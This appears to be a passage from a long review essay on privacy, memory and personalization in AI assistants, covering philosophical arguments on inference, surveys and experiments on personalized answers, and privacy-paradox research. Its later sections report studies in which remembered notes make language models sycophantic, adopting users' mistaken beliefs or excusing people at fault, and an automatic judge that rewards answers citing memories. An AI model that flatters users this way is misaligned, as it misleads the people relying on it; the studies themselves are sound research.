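The arguments so far assume that drawing a conclusion can be wrong in itself. Mainz (2022) argues in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that an inference doesn't violate anyone's right to privacy if the facts behind it were fairly obtained. In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, a treatment that does the work of the kidneys. Smith doesn't realize that this reveals kidney failure, which he wouldn't want Tom to know about, but Tom can hardly avoid inferring it. Mainz compares this with Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution that arises from a just starting point by just steps is itself just. If Tom learned each fact legitimately and reasoned correctly, it is hard to say which step wronged Smith.

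Mainz replies to Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, who think that people give up privacy only over what they mean to make public. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to support research without realizing that a specialist can tell from it that she has a rare disorder. On their view, a researcher who works out the disorder and tells the newspapers violates her right to privacy. They accept that Sherlock Holmes would also infringe it by deducing the disorder from her stories at a party, even if he told nobody. Mainz finds this too demanding. If a data scientist knows that owners of a certain pickup truck nearly always vote Republican, he would have to stop listening to avoid inferring a private-minded neighbour's vote when the neighbour started talking about a new truck.

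Munch takes the other side, and concentrates on statistical inferences, which have this form:

Most *F*s are *G*s.
*a* is an *F*.
So *a* is probably a *G*.

If *F* is "people who avoid both alcohol and raw fish" and *G* is "pregnant", the first line might well be false, which is a reason for caution even before considering rights. Munch is interested in cases where the evidence is good. Most people agree that it is wrong to X-ray someone's safe to see what is inside. Munch asks whether a prediction that reveals the same thing with similar reliability is any better, and goes through the usual explanations of why the X-ray is wrong. Several don't depend on certainty. A manager who passes over an employee because she is probably pregnant harms her just as much as one who has seen her test result. So if the X-ray is wrong because of what people may do with the result, a reliable prediction can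 be wrong for the same reason.

Mainz's strongest point is about human minds, and it is weaker when applied to software. Tom can't help understanding what dialysis means, but a company can decide whether to run a program that turns months of chats into a profile. It has less control over the associations a model makes while reading a message, so a duty not to infer makes most sense for deliberate steps such as profile-writing. Mainz also concedes that if Tom had asked about the dialysis because he knew what it would reveal and knew that Smith didn't, Tom might have obtained the facts by deception, and the principle wouldn't protect him. A company that encouraged small talk about food to learn who was pregnant would be in much the same position.

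Often no person will learn what an assistant has guessed about a user. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that merely knowing something about a person can't violate their right to privacy, and in these cases there may be no one who knows it. Munch later proposed that privacy rights protect people against certain forms of inquiry, which would explain how the US National Security Agency could violate people's rights by collecting their data even if it never looked at most of it. A reply, *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy*, rejects this account and argues that such cases reveal little about privacy itself. If Munch is right, an assistant that searched old chats for signs of pregnancy might wrong the user even if it found none, while one that noticed the possibility while planning meals might not.

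### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed that the law should require companies to justify high-risk inferences before making them. They worried, for example, that Facebook may be able to infer sexual orientation and imminent suicide attempts. High-risk inferences include those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but used in important decisions. A company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. The person concerned could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

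The guess about pregnancy would probably fail this test. Avoiding two kinds of food is weak evidence, and the assistant can book restaurants with cooked dishes without knowing the reason for the diet. The proposal might still allow the same guess if the user asked whether a medicine was safe. A larger difficulty is that Wachter and Mittelstadt had in mind organizations that know in advance what they will predict, such as whether someone will repay a loan. An assistant makes many small guesses in every chat, and nobody can list them beforehand. The right would be easier to apply to a stored profile, because a company could justify its categories in advance.

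Some useful systems also depend on inferring sensitive information. X's Community Notes adds a correction to a post when people who usually disagree find the correction helpful, so it has to infer its contributors' political leanings. Tech Policy Press's *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy* argues that such systems conflict with data privacy law unless people give informed consent.

### Helping someone without a picture of them

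The same problem affects assistants in general, because nobody can help a person without some idea of who they are. A teacher has to judge what a pupil understands, and even choosing which language to answer in requires an inference. Delacroix and Veale accept that personalization has clear benefits, including technology that better fits individual needs.

The best reply is that an assistant can usually help without a full picture of the user. A waiter who hears "no wine, and nothing raw" can recommend a dish without guessing the reason. The reason for a request matters more in medicine, but there the assistant can ask, or can give a conditional answer, such as that people who are pregnant should check with a doctor before taking a certain tablet. A pregnant user then gets the warning, and the assistant doesn't have to guess whether it applies. Such answers are longer, though, and too many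 of them would give users a lot of warnings that don't apply to them. The reply also fails in cases like Wadsworth Kaplan's vaccination, where no one knew which question to ask. These arguments therefore support an assistant that infers only what the task requires, which is sometimes a lot.

### From the state to the assistant

Carter's argument faces a narrower objection. Carter was explaining why people should have equal standing, above all in their dealings with the state, but doctors, teachers and friends assess people's abilities all the time, and a tutor could not teach well without doing so. The philosopher Christopher Nathan made a version of this objection, arguing that opacity respect threatens to rule out ordinary judgments between individuals. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) replied by distinguishing two versions of the theory. In the first, only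 the state owes people opacity respect. In the second, individuals owe it too, but only for the basic capacities that make someone an agent, while the state must also refrain from assessing certain other capacities.

If the wider version is right, an assistant may assess how much statistics a user knows but should not judge whether the user is fit to run their own life. A defender could also argue that a large AI company is more like a state than a tutor, since it applies one policy to a vast number of people who can't see how it assesses them. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can't tax or imprison anyone and users can leave. It is most convincing when the assistant uses its estimate to decide what a user may see or do, and least convincing when a student has asked the assistant to find gaps in their knowledge.

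### Users who want the assistant to know them

Some users want an assistant to model and remember them. The disabled participants who welcomed memory would have more work to do if an assistant declined to model them. Refusing to model these users out of respect for them looks paternalistic. It also fits badly with Benn's view of people as choosers, since a chooser can choose to let someone watch.

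Defenders of less modeling can answer that their reasons support a default that users could change. People can release others from duties owed to them, so a user who asks the assistant to draw conclusions about their health isn't wronged when it does. Defenders who say this give up the claim that modeling is wrong even when the user wants it, but they keep most of the protection for people who never asked to be modeled. A user's permission can't cover a partner or colleague who appears in their chats, and a general "get to know me" doesn't clearly include guesses about a pregnancy.

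Delacroix and Veale would add that preferences are malleable, so a system that profiles people may also change what they want, perhaps including making them want a deeper profile. That may be true, but the same argument could be used to dismiss almost any preference, including a preference for privacy. It is safer to believe users who say they want the assistant to know them and to make sure they can change their minds, which requires that the assistant be able to forget what it has learned about them.

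## Whether remembered information makes answers better

When users refuse to let an assistant model them, how much they lose depends on how much modeling would improve its answers. OpenAI's recall scores don't measure that improvement. Asking users which answers they want is a more direct measure, though people can like an answer that serves them badly.

### Which answers people want personalized

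For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States in spring 2025, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each person saw 20 questions someone might ask a chatbot, drawn at random from a list of 60, and ticked the ones they would want a personalized answer to. The survey's example of such an answer was a birthday message that rhymes because the chatbot already knows the user likes rhymes.

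| Question | Wanted a personalized answer |
|---|---|
| What to make for dinner tonight | 65.7% |
| How to describe strengths and weaknesses in a job interview | 63.2% |
| Vacation spots for solo travelers | 62.4% |
| Therapy approaches for managing anxiety | 56.5% |
| Low-risk investments | 47.8% |
| Side effects of common blood pressure drugs | 43.2% |
| The first woman to win a Nobel Prize | 30.9% |
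| How to play charades | 21.5% |
| A Python function that calculates a factorial | 20.6% |

A third of participants didn't want a personalized answer even to a question about dinner. On average, participants wanted one for 48 percent of the questions the researchers classed as subjective and 34 percent of the objective ones, and more often for personal matters than for work. This fits the view that an assistant should use context to decide whether to personalize, since the same person may want it in one conversation but not in another.

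Almost a third of people wanted a personalized answer to the question of who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, even though the answer is Marie Curie for everyone. They may have wanted it in a style they like, or they may have ticked boxes without much thought. If careless ticks are common, the figure for dinner is too high as well. The question also didn't mention any tradeoff, so people didn't have to say what they would let a chatbot keep about them in return for better answers.

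Wang and colleagues also asked people to write a general instruction telling a chatbot when to personalize. The most common theme was not to personalize for work, which 22 percent of people wrote, while 9 percent wanted personalization only for work. Only 34 people wrote "always" or something similar, and 7 wrote "never". Many instructions were too vague to follow, such as one that asked for personalization wherever "a unique response is required". The rule against personalizing for work also fits poorly with people's answers about individual questions, where preparing for a job interview ranked second out of 60 for personalization. People seem to know what they want when they see a particular question but find it hard to write a rule in advance, which is a problem for controls that depend on such rules.

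### The double bind

Black participants wanted a chatbot to take their race into account for 16.7 percent of the questions, compared with 11.1 percent for White participants. Women wanted their gender taken into account for 23.0 percent and men for 19.9 percent. The groups differed more in what worried them. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average ratings were:

| Worry | Black | White | Women | Men |
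|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overly generic answers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Stereotyped answers | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

Wang and colleagues call this a personalization double bind, adapting an idea from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. Hirji describes choices in which every option makes a person play a part in their own oppression. If a Black woman turns personalization on, she may get answers based on stereotypes, which would be direct discrimination. If she turns it off, she may get answers that suit a typical White man better than they suit her, which would be a form of indirect discrimination. The argument that people far from the default user have the most to gain from deep memory covers only the second risk.

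More than half of each group said they would turn on each of four kinds of personalization, including one based on whatever the company knows about them. A company's settings data alone would therefore show almost no difference between groups with very different worries.

The differences between groups in what people want are modest, and for most questions people in every group didn't want race or gender used at all. The survey may also have encouraged the worry about generic answers. Before that question, participants read that internet users tend to be educated, suburban, wealthy, and Asian or White, and that answers might target this "mainstream user", which gave anyone who didn't fit the description a reason to worry. The question about stereotypes had no such introduction, and it produced the larger gaps.

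The chatbot's name and face also affected how often people wanted personalization. Some participants saw a chatbot called Kate with a White woman's face, and others saw one called Imani with a Black woman's face. Participants wanted personalization for 43.5 percent of questions from Kate and 40.6 percent of questions from Imani, although the questions came from the same list.

### What users' own chatbots recommended

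To find out what chatbots actually do, Wang and colleagues recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 users of Gemini. These people switched personalization on, pasted 13 questions into their own accounts and sent back the answers. Seven of the questions asked for five recommendations and matched topics in the survey, which allowed a comparison between what people want and what they get. The researchers measured personalization as

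*P* = 1 − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄ + *r*₅) / 5

where *r*₁ to *r*₅ are the shares of users who received each of the five most common recommendations. If everyone gets the same five, *P* is zero. By this measure, the chatbots personalized more than people in the survey wanted on five of the seven topics, and less on cuisines and dating apps.

But *P* measures how much answers vary, and answers can vary for reasons other than personalization. Suppose a chatbot picks five films at random from a list of 50 for each user. Each film would be recommended to about 10 percent of users, so *P* would be about 90 percent without any personalization. Language models choose their words partly at random, and there are many more well-known films than well-known cuisines, so *P* would tend to be higher for films even without personalization. Asking the same question from the same account several times would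 have shown how much variation to expect from chance. Without that baseline, the finding that chatbots personalize more than people want is weak. The finding also compares a share of recommendations with a share of people, and the two need not match.

Low values of *P* are easier to interpret. ChatGPT included both Italian and Mexican food in the five cuisines it suggested to 378 of the 387 users who got a usable answer about dinner. It suggested Ethiopian food to only four of them, Chinese food to three and Vietnamese food to one. Few of these users can have received a suggestion based on what they usually eat, although people in the survey wanted personalization more for dinner than for any other topic.

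When recommending dating apps, ChatGPT did adapt some answers to the user, but often wrongly. It suggested an app aimed at queer people to 14 of 77 queer users. When the researchers queried the underlying model directly, without a user's account, it never suggested such an app, so account information probably influenced the recommendations. But only two of the 60 people to whom ChatGPT recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, identified as queer men.

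The comparisons between groups are more reliable because they do allow for chance. The researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and compared the real differences, such as those between men and women, with the shuffled ones. Most of the real differences were no larger. But both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and Californian neighborhoods. The gaps in card fees and neighborhood incomes were small, but American law restricts housing and credit advertising that treats people differently by gender. Film suggestions hardly differed by gender, even though 37 percent of survey respondents wanted them to.

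In spring 2025, chatbots seem to have given generic answers more often than stereotyped ones. Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite because they stated the user's identity in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues repeated one of these experiments, adding a sentence that asked the model to keep in mind that the user was Black, it recommended the film *Black Panther* every time. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended it to one of 400 users, half of whom were Black. Stating a trait in the prompt can evidently affect answers much more than having the same trait in a real user's history. ChatGPT's memory has since become much fuller, so its answers may now differ more from one user to the next.

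### Whether people turn memory off after seeing it

Before pasting in the questions, the ChatGPT users opened their lists of saved memories. Sixty percent had at least one entry, but 68 percent of all 400 users hadn't known the feature existed, including 55 percent of those with entries. After reading their entries, 23 percent planned to remove something and 36 percent thought they might. Only 21 percent of people with entries agreed to share them with the researchers for free, but 44 percent did so when offered 40 cents, which suggests that stated privacy worries can be a poor predictor of what people do.

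At this stage, 91 percent said they would use memory in future, but at the end of the study only 26 percent preferred to keep personalization on. For Gemini, whose users saw a notice about personalization from their search history, the figures were 92 and 27 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that seeing personalization at work changes people's minds far more than reading about it does.

The two figures come from different questions, however. The first was "Will you use this memory feature in your ChatGPT usage?", which people could answer yes or no. The second was whether they would like instructions for turning personalization off. They could answer yes, that they already knew how and would do it themselves, or that they preferred to keep it on. Two of these three answers meant turning it off, and none suited someone with no plans either way. The researchers had also told everyone to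 switch memory on for the study and promised to show them how to switch it off afterwards, so some participants may just have been restoring their earlier settings.

The Gemini result doesn't remove this doubt, since those users answered very similar questions. Some people probably did change their minds, perhaps after seeing 13 answers that personalization hadn't improved. But the 65-point fall doesn't measure how many people did. Asking the first question again at the end would have been a fairer test.

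### Answers with and without a person's own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 87 participants compared chatbot answers written with and without stored information about them, which people in the field study could not do. Each participant used a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to generate a profile of themselves and a list of their recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, software found the nine most similar stored entries. One of three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5, answered twice, once with those entries in its prompt and once without. The participant saw both answers side by side, without labels, and said which they would prefer to receive.

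The researchers also varied the instructions for using memory. The conservative version told the model to use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. The ordinary version told it to personalize where relevant. The aggressive version told it to always look for connections with the user's life and mention relevant memories explicitly.

| Instructions | Preferred no memory | Preferred memory | About the same |
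|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |

These percentages are based on 821 judgments. If these were split about equally among the three sets of instructions, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 points between the first two columns. The small gaps under conservative and ordinary instructions are therefore consistent with memory making no difference overall. The gap of nearly 15 points under aggressive instructions is probably real, so the clearest result is that people disliked answers that emphasized how much information the model had about them.

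Results also varied by model. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred Claude's answers with memory by 48.1 to 36.5 percent and GPT-5.2's by 44.1 to 34.9 percent, but they preferred Gemini's answers without memory by 59.5 to 30.7 percent. Memory may help when a model uses it well. However, no mix of the three models' results would produce the overall result for ordinary instructions, so either some data is missing from the breakdown or one of the figures is wrong.

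Two of the examples show that whether memory helps depends on the question. One participant asked whether to watch "them" all at once or over several evenings. The model without memory had to ask what "them" meant, while the model with memory recognized the Spider-Man trilogy and suggested three evenings. The participant slightly preferred the answer with memory. Another participant had a presentation due the next day and asked when to work on it. The model with memory scheduled the main session for noon because an entry described the user as most productive then. The participant much preferred the answer without memory, which proposed late morning or early afternoon and asked what time it was. Neither participant gave a reason, but the model needed the detail about the films to answer the first question. It could make a reasonable plan for the presentation without the detail about noon,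 which only made the plan more rigid.

For each participant, an AI evaluator looked through 100 candidate pairs of answers, and the researchers kept the 15 in which memory had made the largest difference. For ordinary questions the two answers would presumably be more alike, and more people would call them equal. The results therefore show what people think when memory changes an answer substantially, but not how often that happens.

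People's choices were also unstable. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer as before in 68 percent of cases. The figure was 74 percent when they had originally found one answer much better, and 59 percent when they had found it only slightly better, which is not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. This suggests that the choice between two decent answers often matters little to people, though they may still have preferences about memory.

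### Why automatic judges overrate memory

Developers often have one language model judge another's answers because they can't ask a person about every one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested such judges on 291 pairs of answers for which the participant had a clear preference. Participants chose the answer with memory in 45.0 percent of these pairs. GPT-5.2, shown the question, the memories and both answers, chose it in 67.2 percent. Skywork, which other researchers had trained to score answers as people would, chose it in 81.1 percent.

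When the researchers removed the memories from Skywork's input, it chose the answer with memory only 19.6 percent of the time, although the answers hadn't changed. It seems to have favored any answer that matched the memories in its input. A company that used such a judge to improve its assistant could train the assistant to mention personal details more and more, raising its test scores while making users less satisfied.

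GPT-5.2's judgments agreed with the participants' choices 58.1 percent of the time. Always guessing that people would prefer the answer without memory would have been right 55.0 percent of the time. The researchers did better with a simple statistical model built from participants' own choices:

*p* = σ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₂*x*₁₂)

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the participant prefers the answer with memory. Each *x* is a score on one feature of the pair, such as how much longer the answer with memory is, and each *w* is a weight learned from the data. The number *b* is a constant, and σ again turns the total into a value between 0 and 1. The model predicted the preferred answer correctly 72.8 percent of the time for participants whose choices weren't in its training data.

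The strongest predictors of which answer people chose had nothing to do with memory. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of extra headings nearly doubled the odds that people would choose the answer with memory, and a similar increase in its relative length raised them by about 77 percent. Greater relevance of the memories to the question raised the odds by about 47 percent, while assuming more about the user than the question warranted lowered them by about 18 percent. People cared whether the model used memory sensibly, but they may often have chosen the answer that was longer or better laid out. Two answers from the same model can differ in length and layout by chance, which adds noise to any comparison of answers with and without memory.

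### What memory does to accuracy

People can judge whether a dinner suggestion suits them, but they often can't tell whether an answer about medicine is right. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy with a benchmark called MIST, which has 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on moral choices. For each question, language models wrote an earlier chat in which an invented user expressed a plausible mistake. In one chat, the user believes that a knee normally bends no further than 115 degrees, and the assistant goes along with it. The model being tested later has to choose the normal range from a list that includes both 115 degrees and the correct answer, 135.

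The researchers gave the model either the full earlier chat or short notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS or Zep. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 answered correctly.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 87.9% | 94.8% |
| The full earlier chat | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 55.7% |
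| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 62.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 78.6% |

Memory lowered accuracy on science and medicine by about two points. On moral questions, Mem0 lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy to close to the 50% expected from guessing. The other four models that Bensal and colleagues tested also did much worse on these questions with memory than with the full chat.

Their main measure was sycophancy, which they define as

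*S* = P(*y* = *y*\* | *y*⁰ = *ŷ*)

*S* is the probability that a model gives the user's wrong answer, *y*\*, when its answer without any earlier chat, *y*⁰, was the correct one, *ŷ*. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moral questions, *S* rose from 1.6 percent with the full chat to 40.2 percent with Mem0. The science figures for *S* are less trustworthy because those for GPT-5.2 exceed the rate at which it abandoned correct answers for any reason, which is impossible by definition. The accuracy scores in the table don't have this problem.

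The notes probably did more damage than the full chat because the memory systems Mem0 and MemOS save mainly what the user said. They can keep a note that the user thinks 115 degrees is the maximum but leave out the assistant's correction. On moral questions, Mem0 produced almost as much sycophancy when the assistant in the earlier chat had criticized the user's view (42.1 percent) as when it had supported it (43.7 percent). The figure fell to 6.9 percent when the user accepted the criticism, because Mem0 could then record that the user had changed their mind.

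When the researchers made Mem0 process the assistant's messages as well as the user's, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0 to 20.3 percent. Replacing Mem0's notes with a short prose summary of the whole chat reduced sycophancy to 12.8 percent. Both changes slightly improved scores on a separate test of recall. Warning the model that memories might contain mistakes reduced sycophancy less and made recall slightly worse.

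The benchmark can't show whether memory makes answers less accurate in everyday use, because every invented user in the main tests was wrong about something. When Bensal and colleagues invented users with correct beliefs, Mem0's notes turned about 38 percent of the model's wrong answers on science and medicine into right ones. The notes seem to make a model more likely to agree with whatever the user believes, which helps if a diver knows which camera they own but hurts if a patient has a mistaken idea about their knee. The overall effect would then depend on how often users are right when the model is wrong, which nobody has measured in real conversations.

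A model that has read about a user's values might take a moral question as a request for advice that fits those values. Zuckerberg's argument for agents that share their users' goals seems to favour that reading, but MIST counts it as an error. The loss of accuracy on science and medicine is much smaller but harder to defend, because the correct answers there don't depend on the user's values.

### Whether memory makes assistants too agreeable

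Many questions people ask an assistant have no agreed correct answer. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts, using real conversations instead of invented ones. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot built for the study, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models about ten conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all ten. The researchers rewrote each story so that any student might have told it, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

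Each model answered with no earlier context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. The table shows the share of sycophantic answers without context and the percentage-point change when context was added.

| Model | No context | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
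| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the five models, a short profile made answers much more agreeable than the full conversation history did. As with MIST, distilled notes did more harm than the conversations they summarized. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more influence than the information in the profile. That would also fit the 87-person comparison, where stronger instructions to personalize made people like the answers less.

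Neither kind of user context significantly changed the answers of GPT 5.1, the newest model in the test, so memory doesn't have to make a model more agreeable. For some of the other models, part of the effect may have come from the length of the conversation rather than from information about the user. Adding long conversations without personal details made Llama 4 Scout's answers more sycophantic by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 9.

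The study measures whether models agree with people whom a forum judged to be at fault, which isn't the same as accuracy, because a forum can be unfair. Still, it's hard to see how knowing a student well could justify a kinder view here, since the students hadn't lived through the conflicts and nothing in their histories could show that the person in the story had behaved well.

Jain and colleagues found a different pattern for political topics. They asked two of the models to explain one policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes, and had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding a student's history improved the match significantly only when the model could also describe the student's politics accurately. Presenting a policy from the user's side requires information about the user, unlike agreeing that the user did nothing wrong, so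 better user models would probably increase political sycophancy in particular.

### Advisers and debating partners

Not every experiment finds that personal information makes models give in. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, distinguish between a model adapting its manner, such as how warmly it responds to the user's feelings, and adapting its substance, meaning whether it accepts the user's beliefs and keeps to its own position. They gave nine models questions with and without a description of an invented user's traits, such as age, education and personality. Another model compared each pair of answers, so a score of 50 percent means the description made no difference.

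When people asked for personal advice, the personalized answer was more emotionally supportive than the generic one in 65.8 percent of pairs, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8 percent. Knowing something about the user apparently gave models grounds to suggest that the problem might not be what the user thought it was. On conflicts from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, the personalized answers were again warmer but assigned blame in the same way as the generic ones.

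Personalization did make the models give way more in debates. Each model argued for a position, and the user replied only that they strongly disagreed. In 72.6 percent of pairs, the answer written with a description of the user was more open to the user's view than the answer written without it. In the one model checked, adding a few demographic facts also had this effect but adding a neutral passage did not, so the personal content mattered, not just the extra length. On factual questions, personalization had no systematic effect.

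Longer debates gave a less clear result. One model defended a position for ten rounds against another that played the user. Giving the first model information about the user didn't make it change sides significantly more often, except when the opponent also filled its arguments with invented personal experience. In that case, the model may have been responding to the more moving arguments rather than to the information about the user.

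Kelley and Riedl found no change in how models assigned blame, while Jain and colleagues found a large one in several models. This may be because Kelley and Riedl gave the models a description of the user without saying what to do with it, whereas Jain and colleagues told them to personalize. Neither study used the memory of a commercial assistant. Kelley and Riedl also invented their users, and the *Black Panther* result shows how strongly models can react to traits stated in a prompt. Their scores also depend on an automatic judge, though it assessed particular qualities, such as warmth, rather than guessing which answer a person would like.

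Together with MIST, these experiments suggest that the risk depends on the kind of information the assistant remembers. A note that someone believes they are always the reasonable one in a quarrel gives a model much more to agree with than a note that they use a wheelchair or own two cameras. PersistBench found a similar weakness when stored beliefs were relevant to questions that needed a neutral answer.

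### When people prefer an answer that serves them badly

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people liked being flattered, so a company can't rely on their ratings to correct the problem. The researchers asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half, chosen at random, got a version that treated their behaviour as justified, and the rest got one that treated it as unjustified.

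People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their own behaviour. But they rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. In a separate experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a single answer. They also preferred the approving answer, and it had a larger effect on how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

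The comparison exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery because the other chatbot was persistently critical. A neutral one would probably have produced smaller differences. It was also impossible to tell who had been at fault in the 800 conflicts, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right. In the second experiment, though, the forum had judged the person to be wrong, and the approving answer moved readers away from that judgment. Some participants called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair", so they may not have noticed that it was flattering them.

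Cheng and colleagues didn't test memory, but their result limits what the 87-person comparison can show. If memory makes some answers more approving, some people may have voted for memory because they liked being told they were right. A user might also reject the more useful answer because it drew on memory to bring up an unwelcome blood test result.

Users' preferences are better evidence that memory helped for some questions than for others. Someone who asks what to cook is the best judge of whether a suggestion appeals to them, so their preference is good evidence. Someone who asks whether they owe their sister an apology wants a view other than their own, so finding the answer pleasant to read is weak evidence that it was good. The 87 participants said which answer they would rather receive, but nobody checked later whether the presentation was ready on time. Following people for a few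 weeks and asking how the advice turned out could show whether the answers they preferred were also the ones that helped.

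## What people's privacy choices show about what they want

Companies can count how many users leave memory switched on, which is evidence of whether people want an assistant to remember them at all. Ratings of individual answers can't show this. The count would measure revealed preference (what people's choices are taken to show they want) rather than stated preference (what they say they want when asked).

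People often tell surveys that they care a great deal about privacy, yet seem to give personal information away for very little. Researchers call this reported gap the privacy paradox. If people's choices show what they want better than their survey answers do, a company whose users leave an AI assistant's memory on can say that they want it. But if people mostly choose out of habit, ignorance or a sense that they have no alternative, the number who leave memory on is much weaker evidence that they want it.

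### The shoppers who confided in a sales bot

In one of the earliest experiments, people gave their information to chatty software, much as they do with today's assistants. Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001), in *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, brought 206 people, nearly all students, to a laboratory in Berlin to shop online for a camera or a winter jacket. Participants would spend their own money, and a lottery entitled one in ten to a 60 percent discount.

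Participants first answered a questionnaire about privacy and signed one of two privacy statements. One named their rights under European law and said a reputable company would receive their data. The other said the data would go to an anonymous organization and that the researchers didn't know how the organization would use it.

In the shop, an animated sales bot called Luci invited customers to enter their home address, without giving a reason, and then offered them 56 questions. Some helped to choose a product, such as how strong a zoom the customer wanted. Others were too personal for a shop to ask, such as how photogenic or conceited customers thought they were. Every question had a "no answer" button.

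The researchers sorted the 171 people with usable data into four groups according to the questionnaire.

| Group | People | Gave home address | Disclosed a lot to the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few worries | 42 | 64% | 100% |
| Worried about being identified | 34 | 24% | 97% |
| Worried about being profiled | 45 | 36% | 78% |
| Worried about both ("privacy fundamentalists") | 50 | 26% | 78% |

The last column shows how many people scored in the top third of a disclosure index. The index took account of how illegitimate, unimportant or difficult an earlier group had found each question. Participants answered about 86 percent of the questions on average, and so did the fundamentalists. The harsher privacy statement made no difference to how much people told the bot. Spiekermann and colleagues called the results alarming and concluded that people don't act on their concerns.

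But the table shows that concern did matter. People with few worries were more than twice as likely to give their address as the fundamentalists, who worried most, and they also told the bot more. We still need to explain why a quarter of the fundamentalists gave their address without getting anything in return, and why most of them answered nearly everything else.

One possible reason is that the answers seemed useful and harmless. The researchers had told participants that the search engine needed truthful answers, and few people would expect harm from a shop knowing how often they buy a jacket. The conversation may also have encouraged them to answer, since most said afterwards that they liked it. The experiment can't show how much the conversation mattered, because nobody got the same questions on an ordinary form.

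### DVDs, loyalty cards and pizza

*The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) traces the paradox's name to a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne, who found that people disclosed more than they had said they would. This result is harder to explain away than a mismatch between general worries and a particular purchase.

Solove also describes a German experiment with two online DVD shops. One charged a euro less but asked for the customer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for year of birth and favourite colour. Three quarters of participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection, but nearly all bought from the cheaper shop. In an American survey, 87.5 percent of people who were highly concerned about companies collecting information such as their name and address had signed up for a loyalty card with their real details.

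In the best-known example, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker studied MIT students who were signing up for digital wallets to hold bitcoin. They offered one group a free pizza in return for the email addresses of three friends, and Stanford News (2017) reported that an "overwhelming majority" gave them. The study's figures suggest that the pizza changed few students' choices, because nearly all of them would have given the addresses for free. About 5 percent of students protected their friends' addresses when offered nothing, and about 2.5 percent did when offered pizza.

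The addresses belonged to the students' friends, who got no pizza, so the result is better evidence of how carefully students treat other people's information than of how they value their own. It is still relevant to assistants because ChatGPT's memory files contain details about users' partners, children and colleagues.

### How closely concern and behaviour are linked

Analyses that pool many studies find a weak link between people's privacy concerns and their behaviour, although single experiments can make people look entirely inconsistent. *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, by Dienlin, Masur and Trepte, cites two such analyses. The first combined 37 studies and found a correlation of −0.13 between concern about online privacy and sharing information online. The second found a correlation of −0.06. A correlation of −1 would mean that sharing fell in exact step with concern,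 and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Squaring −0.13 gives 0.017, so differences in concern account for less than 2 percent of the differences in sharing in the first analysis.

An effect this small is easy to miss. Dienlin and colleagues calculate that a study would need 762 people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.13, but the median study in the first analysis had 300. Some of the researchers who found no link, and took this as evidence of a paradox, probably had too few participants to detect one.

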